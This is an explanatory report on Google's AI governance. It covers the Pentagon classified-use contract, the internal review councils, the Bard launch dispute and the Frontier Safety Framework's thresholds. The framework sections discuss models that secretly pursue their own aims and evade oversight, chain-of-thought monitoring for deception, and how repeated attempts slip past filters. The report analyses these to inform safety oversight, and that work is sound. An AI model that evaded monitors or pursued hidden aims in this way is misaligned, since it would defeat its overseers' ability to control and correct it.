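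On April 27, Google signed an amendment to its Pentagon contract that allowed the military to use its AI for classified work. In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a spokesperson said the amendment included access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

The text of the amendment is not public, and most of what outsiders know comes from The Information, a technology news site. Its reporting covers three terms that matter for a review:

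- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that neither mass surveillance at home nor autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, are an intended use of the system, and that it "should not be used for" them unless humans have appropriate oversight and control. But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, as CGTN (2026) relayed.
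- Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The limits on surveillance and weapons are probably unenforceable, because "should not" only expresses an expectation and Google has given up any veto over lawful decisions. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) also thought that the wording does not bind the Pentagon. A rule that allows every lawful purpose would let US agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which the experts pointed out is legal and could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

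The term on filters is more unusual. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard if it stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). But Bullock said OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken its assurances too.

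Google approves a model together with its safeguards, including its filters. If a deal gives the customer a right to have those filters changed, the customer may end up using a system that no launch reviewer examined.

### Google's defense and the employees' objections

Google argues that it is supplying a general tool and has not built a weapon. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is giving the Pentagon access to existing models rather than developing custom ones, and called this a responsible way to support national security. Google says it still shares the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

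Google was also under commercial pressure. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that a federal judge blocked enforcement of the designation. Even so, a company in Google's position could still expect to lose business if it refused.

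More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified work. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, they argued that secrecy would prevent Google from knowing how the military used its AI, so Google could guarantee that it wouldn't become associated with harmful uses only by refusing all classified work. This exclusion would be very broad, covering classified work on cyber defense as well as targeting. But the employees had identified the main problem with a narrower rule: Google could not check whether the customer was obeying it.

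Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, proposed a narrower rule in a 25-page draft of contract language and oversight mechanisms, described in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). The draft would have ruled out targeting without human control and profiling people not under specific suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defense. A seven-member body, with two seats for Google Cloud, would have advised on contracts, with delays limited to ten days. If executives overruled the body, AI staff would have learned about it in an annual report.

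Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. According to Turner, they did not give an assessment before Google signed. Turner may not know everything that happened inside the company, and accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms anyway. Turner thinks Google could then have walked away, and that an early refusal might have encouraged other companies to refuse too.

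Turner left over the contract, and a Google director resigned in June over the company's defense work, according to Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. In May, DeepMind workers in the UK voted to unionize over military contracts. None of this changed Google's position. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, and in October news outlets reported that two more researchers had left, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

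### From a fixed exclusion to a weighing of benefits and risks

Google signed the classified contract under the February 2025 Principles, which no longer exclude weapons. The reviewer instead asks whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, called that question "the north star for the analysis" at a staff meeting in January 2026 and said the company had a "robust process" for evaluating defense partnerships, according to Claw Times, citing Business Insider.

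The old exclusion depended on a technology's main purpose, so it might not have stopped the classified contract. Gemini's main purpose is not to injure anyone, and Google could have argued in 2018, as it does now, that it was selling a general-purpose tool. The exclusion would have had more effect on the contract's terms. A reviewer who had to keep Google out of weapons work could have insisted on a binding ban on weapons uses, because without one Google could not be sure of keeping its promise. Now that reviewers weigh benefits against risks, they can treat weak contract terms as one more risk and decide that the benefits are greater.

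Weighing benefits against risks also requires much more information, because the reviewer first has to estimate what the customer will do with the system. Turner argues that Google cannot make this estimate when a contract permits any lawful purpose on a network Google cannot see. Reviewers could still estimate typical use. Most people on the Pentagon's AI platform probably do office work, and the benefits of that are fairly easy to predict. But typical use is a poor guide to the total risk, since a handful of requests to help choose targets could do more harm than millions of requests to edit memos.

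Google also considers whether a project relies on widely available technology, so competitors' decisions can affect the review. Once OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, a reviewer could argue that Google would prevent very little harm by refusing. That argument is reasonable for a single company, but every supplier can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them refuses. A fixed exclusion avoids this problem because it applies whatever competitors do.

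Exclusions can also block beneficial work that falls into a forbidden category, and reviewers may spend their time arguing over definitions. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quotes Hassabis as saying in defense of the change, "Our values and our intent has not changed." Turner answers that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. Turner has the better argument about contracts like this one, where Google was under strong pressure to agree and the uses were secret.

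The drone contest is evidence that reviewers can still say no under the new test, but it was an easier case because the Pentagon had specified what it wanted the technology to do. Together, the two decisions suggest that Google now stays out of some custom weapons work but will sell general access to a military that may use it for similar purposes.

### Whether deal reviewers have to consult frontier evaluations

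No public Google document appears to require deal reviewers to consult the results of frontier evaluations, which test models for catastrophic capabilities. The descriptions of Cloud's committees and the surveillance guidelines date from 2021 and 2022, before the Frontier Safety Framework existed. The Framework requires Google to find a model's remaining risk acceptable before releasing it externally, but a new contract for a model that is already available does not obviously count as a new release. Deal reviewers may still routinely read the evaluation results.

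Deal reviewers would have good reason to consult frontier evaluations, particularly if a contract allows changes to safeguards. Suppose the evaluations show that a model could help carry out serious cyberattacks, and Google releases it because filters block most such requests and it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A military customer might want to remove those filters for lawful cyber operations, and the deal reviewer could not judge that request properly without knowing what the model can do unfiltered. The reported terms of the Pentagon contract do not specify which filters the government can ask Google to adjust.

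Monitoring raises a similar problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Turner expects any credible Google safety case (the written argument that a model's risks are acceptably low) to rely heavily on this monitoring. But Turner believes that the classified version of Gemini runs on servers with no connection to Google, and that the military will not, by default, have people trained to monitor it. Google has not confirmed how the system is set up, and the Pentagon could train its own monitors. If neither Google nor trained Pentagon staff monitor the classified system, a safety case that depends on monitoring would not apply to it, even if the case were sound for the same model on Google's servers.

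## Escalating hard cases to executives, and who can overrule reviewers

The four executives on Google Cloud's deal committee could escalate a contract if they could not agree on it, and the central reviewers could escalate a product. The highest body was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating committee of senior executives from Google's product, research and business sides. The council could overrule the reviewers and make the final decision, so the reviewers' power to stop a launch depended on how these executives behaved. The best public evidence of their behavior comes from Bard, the chatbot that Google released in March 2023 over the reported objections of two reviewers.

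### The Advanced Technology Review Council

The council took cases that might affect several products, because these needed a body with authority over all of them. For instance, a decision about face recognition at Google Cloud also matters to the phone and photo software teams, and a committee inside Cloud does not control those teams. The council also took the most complex cases, cases likely to set a precedent, and cases that lower committees escalated, presumably because those committees could not settle them.

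Google did not explain who could escalate a case. If any reviewer could, someone who objected to a launch could take it to the executives even when a manager wanted it to go ahead. If only the head of the team could, that person decided which cases reached the executives.

The council also set policies for several product areas at once. Reviewers treated a ruling as a precedent, so it could settle dozens of later cases that the executives never saw.

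Google did not name the executives when it first described the group in December 2018, as 9to5Google noted at the time. Two names became public in January 2023 in a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times: Jeff Dean, who then led Google's research and AI work, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs and chief legal officer. Dean left Google in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

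There is a good argument for giving people this senior the last word, because a vice president with a deadline can ignore a human rights specialist much more easily than a council that includes the company's top lawyer. The drawback is that the same executives are responsible for Google's growth, and Google did not describe any members from outside the company.

### Facial recognition and language models

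The council's best-known decision was the 2018 hold on a general-purpose facial recognition service. Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed the hold. According to Google, the council agreed even though the service could have brought in business, and advised the team to focus on narrow uses.

Cloud came back with one such use, a service called Celebrity Recognition. Cloud spent several years designing it, consulted people inside and outside Google, and got the council's approval before releasing what Google calls a "highly constrained" product. Google's one-page summary of the review process links to a human rights assessment of the service by BSR, which also advised on the land-cover dataset.

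Restricting the service to celebrities prevents the most worrying use, identifying ordinary people at a protest, because the software can recognize only famous faces. Some activists and journalists are famous too, so some danger remains. Still, this is close to how an escalation should work. The reviewers proposed a limit, the executives enforced it even though it cost the company sales, and the team then designed a product that stayed within it.

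In 2021 the council considered large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It decided that research could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review.

Google had been arguing internally about these models for some time. In 2020 it decided that a chatbot called Meena was too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today. Later that year Google blocked the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper warning that language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. It pushed both out within months. Gebru had criticized the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct.

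The 2021 ruling guaranteed only a procedure, so executives could launch a model without breaking the rule even if reviewers concluded it was unsafe. Google's summary of the ruling also does not make clear whether a limited public trial counts as a launch.

The council was careful in all three decisions, though the examples come from Google's own progress report. They are good evidence that the council sometimes restrained the company, but not of how often it did.

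### The outside council of 2019

Google also sought outside advice. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Its eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher of technology and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss difficult questions under the Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

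Two of the appointments were controversial. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A group called Googlers Against Transphobia petitioned for her removal over the foundation's positions on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. This comes from *That week old Google AI ethics council yeah already getting shelved* (2025), a misdated repost of older news coverage. The other was Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company that had worked with the US military. The biographies Google (2019) published also mention her earlier work on Global Hawk, a military drone program. Her appointment was bound to attract attention because Google's employees had protested over Project Maven only a year before.

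Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and probably before it had met. In a note added to the announcement, Walker wrote that the council could not function as Google had wanted and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The outside council could not have stopped a product, because Google gave it only an advisory role. But it could have told executives what people with no stake in a launch thought, and the planned summary would have given the public some idea of the arguments. Google has since consulted outside experts, such as BSR, on particular projects. These experts can be very useful to reviewers, but Google decides when to consult them and what to ask.

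### Faster reviews after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Pichai responded by declaring a "code red". Less than two weeks after the release, the ATRC met about Google's own plans, according to a slide presentation described in the article that Khaleej Times republished. The executives discussed products due in May 2023, including an image generator and a new version of AI Test Kitchen.

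According to the same slides, Google used an initiative called "Green Lane" to press the groups that check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. It also planned to help development teams review their own work, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. For a chatbot in Search, Google made accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation priorities. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output without expecting to prevent it.

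Google was in a hurry to review the products in the slides because of a competitor's success, but they were new kinds of generative AI, for which it had relatively few precedents. A faster review can be just as good when reviewers have already assessed many similar features.

The New York Times also reviewed a recording in which Jen Gennai, the head of the Responsible Innovation team, told her staff about an ATRC meeting. She said Walker told the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, asked what concerns they had, and added, "Let's get in line." He told them to speed up AI projects and said that Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards, as Communications Today relays.

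If that account is accurate, the chief executive had already decided that Google would release a chatbot, and one of the council members' colleagues came to tell them. They could still argue about safeguards and timing. The council's decisions were final for the reviewers below it but did not bind the chief executive.

In December 2022 Gennai passed some of this pressure on to the Responsible Innovation team, telling it that it might have to compromise so that products could come out faster, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. A product still needed 100% in areas such as child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness.

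Those numbers are hard to judge without knowing what the score measured. A product that fails one fairness test in five could produce a few awkward phrasings or insult a particular group in every conversation. Few products could reach 100% on fairness, so the threshold had to be somewhere below that. But the reported reason for lowering it was speed, and there is no sign that Google had found the remaining failures harmless.

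### The Bard review

By then, Google's earlier conversational model, LaMDA, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews. Gennai's team had documented that chatbots could state falsehoods, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale.

Shortly before the release, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. In February, an employee posted a message on an internal forum asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

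In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation. They recommended blocking the release, two people familiar with the process told the New York Times. The same people said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

Gennai told the New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said that after the evaluation she escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard only as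 a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

Gennai did not name this group, but her description is very close to how Google had described the ATRC a year earlier, as "a group of senior research, product and business leaders". The group was probably the council or some of its members, but neither Gennai nor Google appears to have confirmed that.

Gennai confirmed that reviewers wrote an evaluation, that she changed it, and that executives approved the release. The report of a deleted recommendation is less certain because it comes from two unnamed people. But Gennai responded that making a recommendation was not the reviewers' role, which makes it more likely that they made one. The claim that she played down the risks comes from the same two people, and she contradicts it. The document is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions.

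A year later an anonymous former employee told a similar story in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* and rejected Gennai's explanation that demonstrations did not normally go through these review steps. A Google spokesperson called the claims old, inaccurate and the opinion of one person. The interview does little to corroborate the earlier reports, since the former employee could have been a source for them.

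Google's published rules allowed the executives to release Bard. They were supposed to decide cases like a chatbot that Google might build into many of its products, and they had to consider benefits as well as risks. Some employees also thought Google had tested Bard enough and that it was safer than its competitors.

The more serious allegation is that Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation to block the release. Executives who read only a list of risks would learn what could go wrong with the product, but not that the people who studied those risks found them too great. If Gennai did remove the recommendation, and the executives did not hear about it some other way, they may have overruled two reviewers without knowing it.

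Gennai's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 ruling on language models. Google said a full AI Principles review ended with a decision. If the reviewers of an experiment were not supposed to give an opinion on the launch, then either Bard did not get a full review or Google did not regard its public release as a launch. Google could fairly read its rules as leaving the decision in escalated cases to executives, so that the staff's part of the review is complete once they have described the risks. Under that reading, reviewers would have had no formal way to oppose the products with the widest effects.

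Calling Bard an experiment helped only to the extent that it changed the product or limited who could use it. Google did release it to only some users at first, and it added disclaimers. But employees told Bloomberg that leaders also chose the label because they thought the public might forgive an experiment's faults.

### Where the Responsible Innovation team went

The team that reviewed Bard had moved into the Office of Compliance and Integrity the year before. Google wanted more centralized governance across its product areas, and called the move a "milestone moment" that showed how mature its process was. The move put the reviewers in an office concerned with following rules, but much of what they assessed, such as stereotypes in generated pictures, required judgment.

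In the layoffs that followed in January 2023, Google's responsible AI staff lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, according to Insurance Journal.

The larger reorganization came in early 2024, when Gennai left her post and most of her staff moved to Trust and Safety. Digital Watch places Trust and Safety inside the global affairs division, and Fox Business reports that Walker ran it. So most of the reviewers then worked for the executive who, by Gennai's account, had told the ATRC to speed up AI projects. A reviewer who wanted to oppose a launch that Walker supported would have been opposing the head of their own division, though this does not show that Walker interfered with any later review.

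Google appears to have last mentioned the ATRC publicly in 2022, and the latest press report of it at work seems to be the April 2023 New York Times article. The Responsible Innovation team last appears in coverage of the 2024 reorganization. Fox Business describes the team as disbanded, but Google said the team's work would continue.

In its report for 2023, Google mentioned "senior-management oversight" of new AI issues but didn't name a committee. The council may still meet, under its old name or a new one, or its work may have passed to the launch forums that Google described in February 2026. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety, signed the foreword to that year's report, which suggests her department now has a leading role in the company-wide reviews.

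### Did the reviewers gain reach or lose independence?

Google explains these changes by saying that its reviews now cover more of what it releases. This explanation has considerable merit, because the old reviews were easy to avoid. In April 2023, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. By the end of that year, Google reported that it was reviewing every generative AI project.

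The former employee quoted by Fox Business is a harsh critic of Google, but some of the complaints support the case for reorganizing. By this account, the team assigned reviews through an online form called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS. A review had no deadline unless someone wrote that a launch was coming, and nobody received an alert if a case sat with a colleague on leave. Some reviewers had no technical background. Reviewers could ask a product team to test something, but the team could refuse. If this is roughly right, the reviewers badly needed a connection to the ordinary launch process, where a team cannot ship until it has completed the required checks.

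The opposing view is that the reviewers lost an independent voice. The same former employee said that after the team moved, reviewers asked less about how a model might affect users and more about how it might hurt the business. Google disputes this account, but the slides from the winter of 2022–23 lend it some support. In them, Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. All three can harm the public, but they are also the risks most likely to lead to lawsuits or regulatory action. The slides predate the 2024 move, so Google was already thinking about risk this way while the team was still together.

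Other employees said it had become harder to object. People who worked on the ethics and safety of new products told Bloomberg that Google had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI tools. Several said that new rules for internal mailing lists, which Google presented as a way to reduce toxicity, in effect policed speech. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who had written about the security and privacy weaknesses of very large models, refused to make the substantial changes that Google's reviewers wanted, published the paper through a university, and later resigned, citing "research censorship" among other reasons. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply the Principles.

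The evidence that reviews cover more than they used to is stronger than the evidence that reviewers have lost independence, which mostly comes from unnamed people and dates from 2023 and early 2024. Both claims are probably true, as a company can review every launch and still make it very difficult for a reviewer to stop one.

But the old structure did not protect independence well either. The dispute over Bard took place while the Responsible Innovation team was intact, with its founder in charge and the ATRC apparently still meeting, so the 2024 reorganization cannot have caused that failure, and restoring the team would not prevent another. Google could protect independence better by requiring that a reviewer's recommendation reach the final decision-makers unedited, with a written record of who overruled it and why. This would take very little time, and executives could still launch whatever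 they chose. No public Google document appears to contain such a rule.

Google withdrew from the Pentagon's $100 million drone contest after an ethics review in 2026, which suggests that reviewers still have some influence over executives. But withdrawing meant giving up only a place in the contest, while with Bard, executives believed that the future of Google's search business was at stake.

### The AGI Futures Council

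The senior council that Google now names in public, the AGI Futures Council, has a different job from the ATRC. It advises Alphabet's board and management on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Google described the council in February 2026 as made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members. Its subjects include spreading the benefits of the technology, priorities for safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards.

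Google presents this council as a complement to the forums that review launches, and does not describe it as approving or blocking launches. It is not a replacement for the ATRC, which ruled on particular products. The council discusses the long-term effects of AGI, so a reviewer who thinks an upcoming product is unsafe has no obvious reason to take the problem there.

Directors who hear about a safety problem can still act on it in a way that no ATRC member could, because a company's board appoints and can dismiss its chief executive. Google described the ATRC as a committee of its own executives, and all of them were in a weak position to resist Pichai. The council could also recommend a general rule, such as a higher standard of evidence for releasing very capable models, which would affect many launches. However, its independence is limited because senior managers help write the advice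 that senior management receives.

The people who run the launch reviews for models and applications now seem to make the final decision in ordinary disputes, although Google DeepMind also has its own councils for its research. Google does not appear to have explained publicly where a reviewer who is overruled in a launch review can appeal.

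## Testing a frontier model for catastrophic capabilities

Launch reviewers and executives weigh many kinds of harm against a product's benefits. For its most powerful models, Google also has to answer a narrower question: could the model help cause a catastrophe? In version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google divides this work into five steps:

1. Risk identification. Google decides which dangers are serious enough to fall under the Framework and how a model could contribute to them.
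2. Inherent risk assessment. Staff test what the model could do without safeguards.
3. Risk mitigation. Engineers add safeguards and protect the model from theft.
4. Residual risk assessment. Staff estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
5. Risk acceptance determination. Google decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

Google repeats these steps on different versions of a model, before and after release. Its AI Principles reviewers also used the idea of inherent risk, but their 2022 method set no limit on acceptable risk. The Framework comes closer to doing so, because Google defines thresholds in advance and attaches consequences to them.

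### Choosing the risks and the thresholds

Google uses its own research, its internal lists of possible harms and outside studies to identify risks. So far, the Framework covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and machine learning research and development (ML R&D) combined with misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. ML R&D and misalignment belong together because a model that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to learn how to control later systems.

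Google sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities the model would need. In a hypothetical case, would-be attackers can easily find instructions for making a dangerous chemical but nearly always fail at one stage of production. Because a model that repeats the instructions would add little, the threshold should depend on whether it can work out what went wrong at that stage, which may be all the attackers need.

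Google measures how much a model helps with misuse by comparing it with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a threshold even if rival chatbots already offer the same help, although Google may consider those rivals later, when it judges the remaining risk.

For each CCL, Google also recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. The recommendations use a security scale from RAND, a research organization. Google added level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-government groups. Level 3 may add measures that prevent one person from gaining access alone, and level 4 may further isolate the weights and strengthen data center security.

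| Area | Threshold | A model reaches it if... | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift TCL | it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| CBRN | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | it helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
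| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | its conversations can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None stated |
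| ML R&D and misalignment | Acceleration level 1 (CCL) | people have used it to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Automation level 1 (CCL) | it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 |

Google considers the drawbacks of tighter security as well as the dangers of theft when it recommends security levels. It accepts that governments might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it expects automated defenses to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. It recommends the highest level for a model that can automate AI research, because anyone with that model and enough computing power could quickly build something far more capable. Google says the recommendations will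 do little good unless other developers follow them too.

### The line between significant and severe harm

Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 to start managing some risks before they became severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the change but objects that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. The problem is clearest for CBRN attacks, where the thresholds for significant and severe harm cover the same kind of attacker and differ mainly in the amount of harm.

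Suppose a model could help someone carry out an attack that kills 30 people. If Google considers that harm severe, the model may have reached a CCL, and Google has to write a safety case. If Google considers it significant, the model has reached only a TCL, and a lighter assessment is enough. Two groups of assessors with identical test results could therefore disagree about what Google has to do.

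The reference to expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, creates another uncertainty. In another invented example, a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 1.1%. The additional expected harm is:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

The attack itself would clearly be severe, but ten expected deaths might count as significant harm. Google does not make clear which of the two figures matters.

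The objection that the boundary is too loose is a good one, because Google could publish a rough range, such as tens or thousands of deaths, without helping an attacker. An exact death toll, though, would suggest more precision than anyone can achieve, and detailed scenarios could give attackers ideas. Google's assessors may also have firmer definitions, since the CBRN thresholds refer to "reference scenarios" that the Framework leaves out.

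The GovAI post also calls the stealth TCL vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. But a model reaches the level if Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, so if the evidence is inconclusive, Google should treat the model as having reached it.

### Early warning evaluations and alert thresholds

Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except in some small, low-risk trials. The assessment consists mainly of early warning evaluations, which are tests designed around particular threats. To test for cyber risk, for instance, staff might ask a model to break into a simulated company network and see how far it gets. Google can add other evidence, such as expert opinion, outside evaluations and reports of incidents involving models already in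 use.

A low score counts as evidence that a model is safe, so testers have to draw out the best performance they can, which researchers call elicitation. They may give the model tools, more computing time, or software that helps it carry out a long task. If testers spend a week on elicitation and a criminal group later spends six months, the group may find an ability the tests missed.

Models also keep improving between assessments. For each CCL, Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below it, to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google does not publish a formula for this, but the idea is roughly:

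alert threshold = CCL − expected progress before the next assessment − margin for error

Suppose a test score of 80 corresponds to the CCL, models gain about 10 points between assessments, and testers want a margin of 5 points. The alert threshold should be 65. If progress doubles to 20 points, a model scoring 64 could pass without an alert and reach 84 before the next full assessment. Testers would have to lower the threshold to 55 or run the tests twice as often, and the Framework allows either. Real alert thresholds can depend on expert judgment, so they will not always be a single score.

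When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of new safeguards. But if the model's capabilities are still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, Google may just change the alert threshold.

Moving the threshold makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy. A model might solve every exercise in a set of hacking puzzles and still be unable to attack a well-defended company. Moving the threshold only because models keep reaching it would be reckless. Google can justify the change by showing that the model still does badly on a harder, more realistic test.

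### Deciding whether to retest an updated model

Google updates its models often and does not repeat the full assessment every time. It regards two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, the long and expensive first stage of training. A later version needs another critical capability assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

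Staff carry out a material capability change assessment after a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. They look at the version's origin, size, scores on general benchmarks and the kinds of data it handles. They may also run shorter forms of the early warning evaluations. Google can use the same assessment on models that are not at the frontier.

Under these rules, a version that improves only at translating Hindi would not need the full tests, but one that was much better at finding security flaws probably would. This seems a sensible way to use testers' time. The rules' weakness is that they rely on general benchmarks, and a version could improve at one dangerous task while its overall scores barely change. The shorter evaluations would help catch this, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

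The Gemini 4 models show how little time there can be between releases. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to safety for Argon on October 13. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google made Carbon available to consumers and businesses on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

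If Carbon came from a new foundational training run, the Framework required a full assessment before its first general release. If Carbon shared Argon's training run, Google had to decide whether Carbon was different enough to need a full assessment. Google would have found it hard to justify skipping the cyber tests, since it advertised the ability those tests measure.

### Adding safeguards and measuring what remains

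Google uses security mitigations, which make it harder for someone to steal or alter a model's weights, and deployment mitigations, which limit the harm a model can do in use. To counter misuse, Google can monitor conversations, suspend accounts, verify users' identities, pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. To counter misalignment, it can also restrict the tools available to a model, audit its actions, and refer suspicious ones to a person.

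Google then has to find out how well these measures work. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests sounds effective, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If Google suspends the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. This calculation understates the risk in some ways, because attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts, but it also overstates the risk because one answer is rarely enough to carry out an attack. A residual risk assessment has to consider the safeguards together and what an attacker could do after getting past one of them.

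The assessors also consider how many people will have access. A private trial with a few hundred known users usually poses less risk than a public launch. They look at past incidents too, and if people have often tried to misuse similar models, Google needs stronger safeguards.

When assessing misuse risk, Google may also consider competitors' models. If another public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, attackers can already use that one, so releasing Google's may add little risk. But every company can make this argument by pointing to the least careful one, as with military contracts. Google's model might also be easier to use, cheaper or better at one step of an attack, so assessors should compare what attackers can do with each model before treating the two as substitutes.

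A model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case, the argument that its severe risks are now acceptably low. For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, Google might argue that an attacker needs help with many steps, that filters block most of those requests, that monitoring catches most users who get some answers, and that Google can suspend those users before they finish. Each claim needs evidence. A skeptical reader should also check whether a single failure could defeat several safeguards at once, such as a way of disguising requests that fools both the filter and the monitor.

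Other safety cases rest instead on evidence that the model is unable to cause the harm. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. If they are right, strong evidence that a model lacks one of these abilities is enough to make the case.

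That kind of argument can support a finding that a model is below a threshold, but it no longer applies once the model has the ability in question. A safety case for a model at a CCL has to rely mostly on its safeguards and, for misalignment, on evidence about how the model tends to behave. Such a case is harder to make than one based on inability, because safeguards can fail and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

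### What it means for a model to pass

Google's rules for accepting a risk depend on which threshold the model has reached:

- Below every threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable for both further development and release. The reasoning is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.
- At a misuse TCL or CCL, Google must judge the residual risk acceptable before an external release. It must also find that the weights are secure enough.
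- At an ML R&D CCL, the same conditions apply, and Google must also judge the residual risk acceptable before a high-risk internal use, such as letting the model automate AI research.
- At the stealth TCL, Google can accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough or if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous.

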